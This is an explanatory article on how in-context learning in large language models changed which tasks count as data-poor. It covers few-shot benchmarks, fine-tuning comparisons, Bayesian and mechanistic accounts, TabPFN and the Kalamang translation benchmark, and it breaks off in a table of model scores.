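# How in-context learning changed which tasks count as data-poor for AI

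## What it means for a task to be data-poor

A data-poor task is one with few solved examples to train an AI system on, such as translating a language that has hardly been written down or forecasting an epidemic in its first weeks. For most of the 2010s, a shortage of examples was reason enough to expect AI to fail, because systems learned each task separately from solved examples of that task. Large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to predict what comes next, depend less on such examples. People now get useful work out of them on tasks with a dozen examples or none by describing the task in words. How well this works varies a good deal between tasks and depends on where the model gets the information that the missing examples would have supplied.

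Suppose a city's transport department has started to receive reports about delivery robots on its pavements. Someone has to sort each report into one of four categories (collision, obstruction, breakdown, tampering) so that it reaches the right team. Because the robots are new to the city, staff have sorted only twelve reports so far, three in each category.

### Learning from labelled examples

The standard way to automate such a job is supervised learning. Engineers collect task examples, which are solved instances of the task. Each example pairs an input (the text of a report) with the correct output, or label ("collision"). They run the inputs through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, and compare its outputs with the labels. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle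 repeats over the whole collection. Training is a search for the weights w that minimise the average error over the labelled pairs, where f(x, w) is the network's output for input x.

The office needs correct labels on new reports as well as a small error on the training pairs. A network with millions of weights can fit twelve reports in countless ways, most of them useless for labelling new ones. If all three tampering reports date from a Saturday, the network could learn to label Saturday reports as tampering. More examples rule out such coincidental patterns, which is why the number of examples became the usual measure of what AI could do. Andrew Ng (2016), in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, called the need for data the Achilles' heel of supervised learning. Ng wrote that a photo tagger required tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech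 recogniser tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio.

The best-known complaint about this came from the psychologist Gary Marcus, whose *Deep Learning* (2018) listed ten concerns about neural networks with many layers, starting with how much data they needed. A person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can say at once whether they have one. Deep learning, Marcus wrote, "currently lacks a mechanism for learning abstractions through explicit, verbal definition". Networks generalised well only when they had a great many examples and the new cases resembled the old ones. This was a fair description of deep learning in 2018. The transport office could have written an excellent definition of "obstruction" but would have had no way to give it to the network.

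### From fine-tuning to the prompt

Reusing what a network had learned elsewhere was already starting to reduce the need for labelled data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large and varied body of data. The data needs no labels, because the next word of each text serves as the answer. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on labelled examples of one task, starting from the pretrained weights instead of random ones. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, pretrained a model on 103 million words of Wikipedia and fine-tuned it to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. With 100 labelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When they added 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled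 reviews.

A hundred is still more than twelve, and every new task still needed its own training run. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, removed the need for that run. They pretrained GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and did not change the weights afterward. Everything specific to a task went into the prompt, the text that the model receives and continues. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt held only an instruction. In the one-shot setting it also held one solved example, and in the few-shot setting it held as many as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, which for GPT-3 was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words.

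In-context learning is when a model does a task better because of what is in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In the notation above, it changes only x, whereas fine-tuning changes w.

The headline test was SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. With 32 examples per task in the prompt, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, an older and far smaller model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. On development data, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to pass BERT-Large. The two models differed in size as well as method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The 17-point gap between GPT-3 and the best system also shows that labelled data was still valuable. But having only a few dozen examples no longer ruled a task out.

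GPT-3's scores also varied widely around the average. It scored 92.0 on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, but only 49.4, about chance, on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On the high-school part of RACE, which uses reading questions from school English exams, GPT-3 reached 46.8%, against 90.0% for the best fine-tuned model. It also did poorly on QuAC, which poses questions in dialogue form. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller versions of the model stayed at chance and the largest did only somewhat better. No version could reliably restore a word spelled backwards, even after a hundred demonstrations. Brown and colleagues noticed that several of the failures involved comparing two pieces of text, and suspected that a model that reads only from left to right is badly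 suited to such comparisons.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also included a test similar to Marcus's schmister example. GPT-3 received definitions of made-up words (a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it) and had to write a sentence using each. All its sentences were at least plausible. There were only a handful of trials, and the test was easier than Marcus's because it required using the word, not drawing inferences from its definition. Still, a model could now take a verbal definition as input and make some use of it.

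Since then, developers have added post-training, a later stage that shapes how a pretrained model behaves and solves problems, often by rewarding correct results. An early form trained a model called FLAN on many tasks phrased as instructions. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 in over 80% of zero-shot evaluations, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). Context windows have also grown. Anthropic's overview page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of one million tokens for that September 2026 model, nearly 500 times GPT-3's. That is about 2,500 pages, at the rate of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens given in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* A prompt can now hold a whole reference book, or hundreds of examples or more, a setting researchers call many-shot.

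### Twelve reports, three methods

The transport office, then, has three options. It can train a classifier from scratch, fine-tune a pretrained model, or write a prompt.

Training a large network from scratch on twelve reports is close to hopeless, though older, simpler methods can learn something from a small set. *RAFT* (2021), a benchmark of real classification tasks, allowed 50 labelled examples per task, on the grounds that people will seldom label more when they have only a few thousand items to classify. AdaBoost, a classical method, averaged 0.514 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of relevant items a system finds with the share of its hits that are right. Crowdsourced human workers averaged 0.735. GPT-3 with no examples averaged 0.292, so in its first years an instruction alone could produce worse results than a simple algorithm trained on 50 examples.

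With twelve examples, prompting works better than fine-tuning. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) tested two tasks close to the office's, sorting news stories into four categories with three examples of each, and questions into six categories with two of each. In-context learning with a small open model beat two fine-tuning methods by a wide margin. By ten examples per category, at least one of the fine-tuning methods had caught up on each dataset. Both datasets are old and public, though, and language models are already familiar with news topics, so the office's task about pavement robots could be harder.

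The number of labelled examples a small fine-tuned model needs to overtake a prompted large language model varies widely by task. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, found that it was about 100 on average. For classifying news by topic, small models needed 40 examples to overtake a large model prompted without examples and 300 to overtake one prompted with them. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, they needed 4,250 and 5,000. Accounting for random variation in the choice of examples and the training run typically doubled or tripled the number needed. The prompted models were GPT-4o mini and others of its time or earlier, so the numbers may well be higher now, although Pecher and colleagues did not find that larger models were consistently better.

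Training can still help when there are hundreds of good examples. *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* (2026) describes a pilot study on extracting medical concepts from drug-safety reports. A small model fine-tuned on about 640 examples had an F1 score of 0.54, while the much larger Llama-4, given no examples, scored 0.42.

It also matters how closely future reports will resemble past ones. A new kind of incident is likely to bring a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is given in use. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), an experiment with artificial grammars, found that fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new material from the grammar the model had been taught. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and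 finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The models often, but not always, generalised more flexibly when the information was in the prompt.

A Swedish health region has done a job much like the office's. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026) tried to pick out medication errors from incident reports by prompting alone. Their first prompt contained examples of past classifications and agreed about half the time with the manual labels, which more than 500 people had produced inconsistently. A prompt that relied on the model's own knowledge reached 67%, and one with written rules reached 75%. The team then added the unofficial rules of thumb of experienced pharmacists and had a second prompt criticise each answer. Where the two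 prompts disagreed, a pharmacist decided which was right and the team revised the text accordingly. The final prompt agreed with two expert pharmacists on 192 of 200 fresh reports, or 96%, though some of that last jump probably reflects cleaner reference labels. The task was not data-poor, because the team had 2,434 carefully relabelled reports to learn from while writing. But they gave the model what they had learned as a page of rules, and the office's staff may likewise get further by writing out what they mean by "obstruction" than by pasting in their twelve reports.

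### Where the information comes from

A model still needs information, but it can now get that information from more places, four in all.

| Source | What it supplies | In the transport office |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Knowledge and skills from pretraining and post-training | What a collision is, how people write complaints |
| The prompt | Instructions, task examples, reference texts | Definitions of the four categories, the twelve sorted reports |
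| Feedback | Information that the model obtains during the task by acting and seeing what happens | The repair team sends back a misdirected report |
| Situation data collected by others | Facts about the case at hand, as distinct from examples of past cases | The new report itself, the robot's location log |

In the GPT-3 tests, the model gave one answer and got no feedback. Feedback matters for agents, which are models that act in steps, using tools, and see the result of each step.

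Situation data usually reach a model through the prompt or a tool, but they should be listed separately because somebody has to collect them. However well a model sorts reports, it can't use one that nobody filed. Arguments about scarce data often confuse situation data with task examples. For instance, the claim that war offers AI too little data can mean that there are few past wars to train on, or that nobody knows what the enemy is doing today. In-context learning eases only the shortage of past wars. The same list can be used to identify what was missing, and which of the four sources made up for it, in each of the cases that follow, from a barely documented language to biological data that developers withheld on purpose.

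A new model can do better on a data-poor task for reasons other than in-context learning. In *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of police crash reports, the larger version of one model reached 93% accuracy and the smaller version 85%. Neither was given examples, so the difference came from their weights. A model may also have learned the answers through contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in its training data. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, found that GPT-3 and other models of the period did surprisingly better on datasets released before their training data was gathered than on later ones. On classification tasks where contamination was impossible, the models rarely did significantly better than always guessing the most common category.

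A fairer check keeps the model fixed and changes only the prompt, preferably on a task that pretraining is unlikely to have covered. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on one such task, recovering a word with random symbols inserted between its letters. It succeeded 8% of the time with an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. They left open whether the model was learning something new or recognising something it had learned in pretraining. Examples don't always help. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction* (2026) compared prompts with and without examples for spotting security problems among software bug reports. On one dataset, Google's Gemini had an F1 score of 0.31 with only the label definitions in the prompt and 0.29 when examples were added.

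## How a model learns a task from its prompt

Examples in a prompt can help a model recognise a task from pretraining or work out a new rule. Recognition is of little use for a task that pretraining never covered, so the value of in-context learning for data-poor tasks depends a good deal on how well models work out new rules. Much of the research on this uses small models trained on artificial data, because nobody has a list of the tasks in a large language model's training text.

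### Inferring the task from the examples

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Ordinary documents stay consistent over long stretches, so to predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, such as a biography. A prompt full of solved examples is an unusual document, but the model infers the task the examples have in common in the same way.

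For a finite list of tasks and independent examples, the account comes down to two formulas, where t stands for a task:

p(answer | prompt) = Σₜ p(answer | question, t) · p(t | prompt)

p(t | prompt) ∝ p(t) · p(example 1 | t) · … · p(example N | t)

The first formula averages the answers each task would give, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt. The second formula makes each weight proportional to the task's prior probability p(t), roughly how common the task was in pretraining, multiplied by how well the task accounts for each example.

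Suppose the transport office uses "obstruction" to mean that a pedestrian blocked a robot, while most people would take it to mean that a robot blocked a pedestrian. After pretraining, the model assigns a prior probability of 0.99 to the ordinary sense and 0.01 to the office's sense. Each example in the prompt describes someone standing in a robot's way and is labeled "obstruction". An example like this has a probability of 0.9 under the office's sense and 0.1 under the ordinary one, so each example multiplies the odds in favor of the office's sense by nine.

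| Examples in the prompt | Odds of the office's sense against the ordinary one | Probability of the office's sense |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% |
| 4 | 6,561 to 99 | 98.5% |

Every example carries the same weight, but the model gets the label wrong after one example and right after three, so its learning would look sudden to someone who saw only its answers. A written definition is one more factor in the product. If the definition were a thousand times more likely under the office's sense, it would raise that sense's probability from 1% to 91% without any examples.

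If the office's sense had a prior probability of exactly zero, every product would also be zero, and the model could not learn that sense from any number of examples.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) show in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that when the prior is above zero, the error falls exponentially with the number of examples, down to a floor that depends on how far the real model departs from an ideal Bayesian one. The rate depends on how well the examples distinguish the right task from the wrong task most easily confused with it. Repeating an instruction in the prompt adds no evidence.

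To test their account, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset whose documents had this kind of coherence. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, learned in context after training on it, and so did LSTMs, an older type. As in large models, results depended on the order of the examples, and giving no examples sometimes worked better than giving a few.

The Bayesian formulas only approximate how language models learn from a prompt. *AutoElicit* (2024) reviews evidence that the models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learning requires when the order of the data carries no information. Under this property, if a forecaster puts the chance of something at 45%, the forecasts it expects to make after seeing one more example must also average 45%.

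### Copying and learning inside the network

Bayes' rule describes a model's answers but not the operations that produce them. A transformer consists of layers, each containing attention heads, which let one position in the text draw information from earlier positions. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) described a simple mechanism they called an induction head. If a prompt mentions a made-up street, "Varnholt Lane", and "Varnholt" appears again some lines later, an induction head attends to the word that followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to predict "Lane".

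1. A head in an early layer has marked every word with the word before it, so "Lane" carries the mark "came after Varnholt".
2. At the second "Varnholt", a head in a later layer looks for positions with that mark and finds "Lane".
3. The head copies what it found, which raises the probability that the next word is "Lane".

Induction heads work even for names that never occurred in pretraining, because they depend on the pattern of repetition and not on what the words mean. In small models, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed at the same point in training at which in-context learning abruptly improved. Their evidence for large models was more indirect. Some heads also match text that is similar but not identical, and these could classify a new report by copying the label of the most similar example.

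Copying can't produce an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as the reverse of a new string of digits. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) make this objection to earlier work that had found only copying in models of DNA.

Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) and others showed that a transformer can carry out a learning algorithm while it reads the prompt. The algorithm is gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction that engineers use to train networks. For example, if the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the number 3, the rule is to multiply by 2 and the right answer is 6.

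Ordinary training would look for a slope a such that y = a·x, starting from a = 0. The first step of gradient descent sets

a = η · average of (xᵢ · yᵢ)

where η is the step size. The average here is (1·2 + 2·4)/2 = 5. With a step size of 0.2, the slope becomes 1 and the prediction for 3 is 3. Two more steps bring the slope to 1.5 and then 1.75, and the prediction to 4.5 and then 5.25.

An attention layer can reach the same numbers without ever storing a slope. Rearranging the formula gives

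prediction = η · average of (yᵢ · (xᵢ · x_query))

The layer compares each example's input with the new input, weights the example's output by the result, and adds up the weighted outputs. Here that gives 0.2 · (2·3 + 4·6)/2 = 3, the same as one step of training. Further layers can carry out further steps. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) gives the full output of a simplified attention layer. The leading term of that output has this form, with a learned matrix in place of the fixed step size. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by other researchers who found transformers approximating faster procedures such as Newton's method.

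These results are compatible with the Bayesian account, since a learning algorithm can compute or approximate the Bayesian answer. It is less certain how much they explain about large language models, because many of the experiments used transformers trained only on regression problems. Breslow and colleagues regard such models as a separate phenomenon from models that pick up in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. They point out that models trained specifically to learn in context generalise poorly. For example, one that had learned linear and cosine functions failed on a combination of the two.

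### Whether examples teach or remind

An early experiment suggested that the examples in a prompt mostly help a model identify a task it has already learned. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in models up to the size of GPT-3, when it should have collapsed if the models had been learning the task from the pairing of inputs and labels. The examples still showed what the inputs looked like, which labels were possible and what format to answer in, which was apparently enough for the models to identify the task.

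Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tried a harsher test, flipping the labels so that favourable film reviews, for instance, counted as negative. Small models kept using the labels' ordinary meanings. Large models followed the flipped labels to a considerable extent, which they could do only by using the pairing of inputs with labels. This doesn't conflict with the finding on random labels, which give a model no consistent alternative to its prior.

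Prompt examples may work partly by reminding the model of memorised training data, a cruder process than recognising a task. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, measured how much memorised data the examples brought out. The inputs without their labels did this most effectively. Few-shot prompts improved performance when the memorisation they brought out reached about 40%, and where examples beat an instruction alone, the gains correlated closely with memorisation. Examples may therefore help less in this way on a truly data-poor task, for which the model has few memorised answers.

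There is better evidence of generalisation from experiments that control what the model saw in training. Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on linear regression problems and varied how many different problems the training data contained. With few, the model treated every new problem as one of those it had memorised. Past a certain number, it solved new problems about as well as the standard statistical method. This qualifies the rule about priors of zero. An ideal Bayesian whose prior covered only the training problems could never have found the new ones, so the training had produced something more general than a list. The new problems still belonged to the same family as the old, as Azizian and Hasan (2026) point out in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*

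A model can also lose this ability as training continues. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes experiments in which models developed in-context learning during training but later relied on answers stored in their weights instead.

Until recently, nearly all the evidence that in-context learning arises by itself came from models of human language, and some researchers thought special properties of language made it possible. Breslow and colleagues tested this by comparing Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, with Qwen3, a family of language models. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it, flipping certain bits or reporting which bit is more common. They wrote the bits as DNA letters for Evo2 and as digits for Qwen3, drawing the symbols at random for every trial. The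 models received no instructions, so the examples were their only information about the rule.

In both the Evo2 and Qwen3 families, each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. With one example, Evo2 did far worse than a program that always guesses the most common output, so its later success came from the prompt. Evo2 gained more from additional examples, while Qwen3 gained more from larger model size. Evo2 was best at copying and local changes, and Qwen3 was better at rules that depend on a single bit or on a summary of the whole string. Evo2 also learned from examples on one real biological task, classifying promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. In-context learning evidently does not require human language, and training a model to predict a large and varied body of patterned data seems to be enough.

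### A model pretrained on invented tables

Developers who generate their own pretraining data can choose the prior. TabPFN, presented in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025), is a transformer that fills in a missing column of a table, such as the diagnosis in a table of patients' test results. For two decades the leading tools for this job had been gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. These models must be trained from scratch on each table and usually need tuning too.

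TabPFN was pretrained only on invented tables, about 100 million of them. To make a table, a program first draws its size, number of columns and difficulty at random. It then draws a random causal graph, a network of quantities in which some determine others through small neural networks, decision trees or other functions. The program feeds random noise into the graph to produce the rows. It picks some of the quantities as columns and one as the target, adds complications such as missing values, and hides part of the target column. The transformer learns to predict the hidden values from the rest of the table. Pretraining took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. Because all the tables were invented, the pretraining data could not have included the real datasets used to test the model.

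A user gives TabPFN a whole real table, with labelled and unlabelled rows together, and it predicts the missing labels in one pass without changing its weights. The model processes each cell using information from the other cells in its row and then from those in its column, so the order of rows and columns makes no difference. Hollmann and colleagues describe the result as an approximation to Bayesian prediction, with the invented tables as the prior.

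The evaluation of TabPFN covered 29 classification and 28 regression datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, with scores scaled so that the worst method on each dataset got 0 and the best got 1. On classification, TabPFN averaged 0.939 without tuning, against 0.822 for tuned CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program. On regression, the figures were 0.923 and 0.875. On classification, TabPFN needed 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours. TabPFN's advantage was consistent, although scaled scores exaggerate small differences and CatBoost still won on some datasets.

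The size limits have risen quickly. The figures below come from the technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) and the documentation page *Models*, both by Prior Labs, the company that develops the model.

| Version | Published | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
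| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 recommended, 20,000 at most |

TabPFN-3.5, the newest version, ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark. Its most accurate variant beat the best method that is not a pretrained table model in 96% of comparisons. On a harder benchmark, BeyondArena, Prior Labs found that tuned combinations of conventional neural networks were still ahead when the rows to predict came from a later period or from a group absent from the labelled rows, such as a new hospital, and when the table was very large. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rival on new groups and later periods. The developers had added invented tables in which the hidden rows come from a different group, so part of the improvement probably came from a broader prior. They had also enlarged the network, and the two effects are hard to separate.

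Other researchers' results are more mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, on medical data. TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher on a diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828), a gap smaller than the variation between runs, and clearly lower on two databases of intensive-care patients (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792). *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports equal performance. TabPFN's speed advantage is less disputed. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), the first study to apply TabPFN to such materials, produced its predictions in a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost.

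TabPFN's pretraining gave it general patterns in how the columns of a table tend to depend on one another, but no facts about diabetes or any other subject. Those patterns help it predict more accurately from a few hundred labelled rows, but it still needs the rows. A language model's training text may include enough about diabetes for the model to make a prediction without any labelled rows.

### Tasks outside pretraining

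If in-context learning depends on a prior, it should work worst on tasks to which the prior gives little or no weight. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained a small GPT-2 model on mathematical functions and then gave it examples of functions from outside the training set. The model did poorly, and tended to use whichever function it had learned in training had the lowest error on the examples in the prompt.

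Theorists have since tried to quantify how much worse a model performs on tasks further from its pretraining. Liu and colleagues derived an upper bound on the error that includes the distance between the pretraining tasks and the tasks in use. They measure it with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least amount of shifting that would turn one distribution into the other. *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (2025) connects performance to context length and to another measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An upper bound limits how large the error can be, but it doesn't show that the error grows with distance. And no one can compute the distance for a large language model without knowing what tasks its pretraining contained.

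Developers can prepare a model for unusual tasks by putting more of them into pretraining. Azizian and Hasan studied pretraining task distributions with heavy tails, in which extreme cases are rare but not vanishingly so. Suppose a single number describes each task, most pretraining tasks lie near zero, and the new task lies at ten. If the pretraining tasks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, the density at ten is about 2 × 10⁻²² of its peak value. Under a heavy-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), it is about 1/1,200 of the peak. If each example favours the new task over a typical one by a factor of nine, as in the office's case, the new task becomes more probable than the typical one after four examples under the heavy-tailed curve and after 23 under the bell curve.

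The trade-off is that the model needs more training data. Azizian and Hasan bound how much worse a model does on new tasks than on its training tasks. This bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Heavier tails reduce the confidence with which the bound holds. Their experiments on simulated random processes agreed with the predicted trade-off.

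Variety in the pretraining tasks also doesn't help if it is the wrong kind. Letey and colleagues found an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on linear regression when the pretraining and test tasks vary in different directions. A simple version of their measure of misalignment divides the spread of the test tasks in each direction by the spread of the pretraining tasks in that direction. If the pretraining tasks have a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in the other, test tasks that vary only in the second direction are nine times as misaligned as those that vary only in the first. Having more distinct pretraining tasks reduced the error on well-aligned test tasks but could increase it on badly aligned ones. The measure also predicted the errors of more realistic transformers, though these too did only linear regression.

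Composition offers a way around a prior of zero. Tong and colleagues consider a task that never occurred in pretraining but is made up of steps that did. For example, an agent at the transport office might read a report, look up the robot's location log, check whether the robot had stopped, choose a label and draft a reply. Even if no pretraining document contains that sequence, the model can identify each familiar step separately, without having to identify the whole task. But errors add up: twenty steps with a 1% chance of error each can leave up to a 20% chance that something goes wrong, and one unfamiliar step can spoil the result. Tong and colleagues also assume the plan is given, so their analysis doesn't show whether a model could find it on its own.

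Tong and colleagues also distinguish an unfamiliar task from a familiar task under an unfamiliar name. In Indian English, "please revert" means "please reply", while in text about programming "revert" mostly means "undo". If a prompt uses such a word the same way throughout, the misleading evidence from the word stays fixed while the evidence from the examples accumulates, so enough examples can outweigh it. If every example uses a different private term, the misleading evidence can accumulate too.

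### A large test with the familiar clues removed

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), the most extensive sceptical study, tested four models on nine tasks, with 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks included deciding whether a string of bits has an even number of zeros (parity), whether a string contains a given pattern, whether one string is another written backwards, and whether a path through a maze is valid. The inputs used as little natural language as possible, so that the models had to rely on the examples in the prompt, which numbered from 0 to 100. Since 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, a model that had learned a task could score at most 95%.

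The table gives the best average accuracy of the four models on five of the tasks, next to the best of three conventional methods. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81% | 84% |
| Parity | 80% | 95% |
| Check a series of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Recognise a reversed string | 61% | 72% |

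The models scored very differently on similar tasks. They averaged 94% on finding a pattern and 63% on checking a path through a maze, although the two tasks have the same formal difficulty. When they had to calculate the vending machine's balance instead of checking it, they scored 16%. The comparison with conventional methods puts the language models at a disadvantage, because the conventional methods trained on 2,000 examples and the prompts held at most 100. De Wynter also counted answers in the wrong format as errors, which lowered some of the scores, especially with few examples.

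Accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, well above the handful usually associated with few-shot prompting. With that many examples, the instruction hardly mattered. When De Wynter replaced it with random words, the models started out much worse but ended up close to the accuracy they had reached with a real description. We would expect this from the Bayesian formula, because the instruction contributes one factor to the product and the examples contribute a hundred.

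De Wynter tested the models on inputs generated at increasing distances from the distribution that had produced the examples, and average accuracy fell with distance under all the main prompting styles. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, gave the best results on several tasks, but its accuracy fell more than three times as steeply as accuracy with bare examples. De Wynter concluded that in-context learning is a real but weak form of learning, which picks up regularities in the prompt's examples but doesn't reliably find the rule behind them.

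That conclusion applies when a model must find a rule from examples alone, in a single answer. In practice, people can state the rule, and the model can use what it learned about the subject in training. The four models tested (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) also date from 2023 and 2024. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which are post-trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and expected them to score higher but remain brittle.

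*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested newer open models on parity, one of the nine tasks, with and without their written reasoning. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was right 58% to 81% of the time, depending on the length of the problem. When filler of the same length replaced its reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 46% and 49%, no better than guessing. Reasoning helped all the models tested except Qwen3-8B. Writing out the steps therefore lets most of these models carry out a rule that they can't apply in one go. Finding the rule is a separate problem, and puzzles and games with deliberately changed rules test more directly how well current models both find and apply a rule.

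## Translating a language with almost no written record

A grammar book contains explanations of a language's rules and translated example sentences. A model can use either or both to translate an unfamiliar language, and researchers disagree about how much the explanations help. Most of their experiments use Kalamang, which about 130 people speak in two villages on the largest of the Karas Islands, off western New Guinea. *A grammar of Kalamang* (Visser, 2022), written after eleven months of fieldwork, is the first comprehensive description of the language. It draws on more than 15 hours of transcribed speech, contains over 1,000 examples and comes with a dictionary of 2,700 entries.

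Translation systems normally learn from far more text than is available for Kalamang. MADLAD-400, a Google system for 450 languages, was trained on about three trillion tokens, according to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025). Aycock, Stap and colleagues counted about 3,300 Kalamang sentences with English translations in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), far too few to train a translation system from scratch.

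### A benchmark built on one book

Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, Visser among them, turned these materials into a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book (2023). A model has to translate short sentences from English into Kalamang and from Kalamang into English, 50 in each direction. The prompt can include three things:

- the grammar book, converted to plain text
- a Kalamang–English word list
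- 375 sentence pairs, separate from the test sentences

The whole book was too long for most models in 2023, so the benchmark also comes with extracts. *Cartridges* (2025) describes two of them. The shorter one, about 50,000 tokens, contains an overview chapter, the word list and a table of morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words). The longer one, about 100,000 tokens, contains the chapters most useful for translation.

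The usual score is chrF, which compares the letters of a translation with those of a reference translation. For sequences of one to six characters, a program works out what share of the translation's sequences occur in the reference (precision, P) and what share of the reference's sequences occur in the translation (recall, R). It averages each over the different lengths and combines them in a formula that gives more weight to recall:

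chrF = 100 · 5PR / (4P + R)

In Kalamang, "sor" means fish, and it becomes "sorat" when it is the object of the sentence. Suppose a model writes "sor" where "sorat" is correct. Everything it wrote occurs in the correct word, so P is 1. But it has only three of the five letters, two of the four pairs and one of the three triples, so R is about 0.48. The score is 53, although the grammar is wrong. A model can therefore score fairly well with the correct words and poor grammar, and a score of 53 on the whole test doesn't mean that 53% of the sentences are right.

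Tanzer and colleagues compared the models with a person who didn't already speak Kalamang and learned it from the same materials. That person scored 57.0 when translating into Kalamang, and the best model of 2023 scored 45.8. Aycock and colleagues call this human baseline somewhat flawed, because the person could have kept learning from the test sentences while translating them.

### Scores with a longer context window

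Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, had a context window of a million tokens, enough for the whole book. It scored 59.1 when translating into Kalamang, a result that Shaw and colleagues describe as better than human. The lead is too small to mean much, because when they ran the test on a later model, the standard deviation of its score was about three points.

The table gives several 2024 and 2025 models' scores for translation into Kalamang. The first five rows come from *MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese developer MiniMax. The sixth comes from Meta's *Llama 4* page, and the last from Shaw and colleagues.

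| Model | No materials | Half the book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
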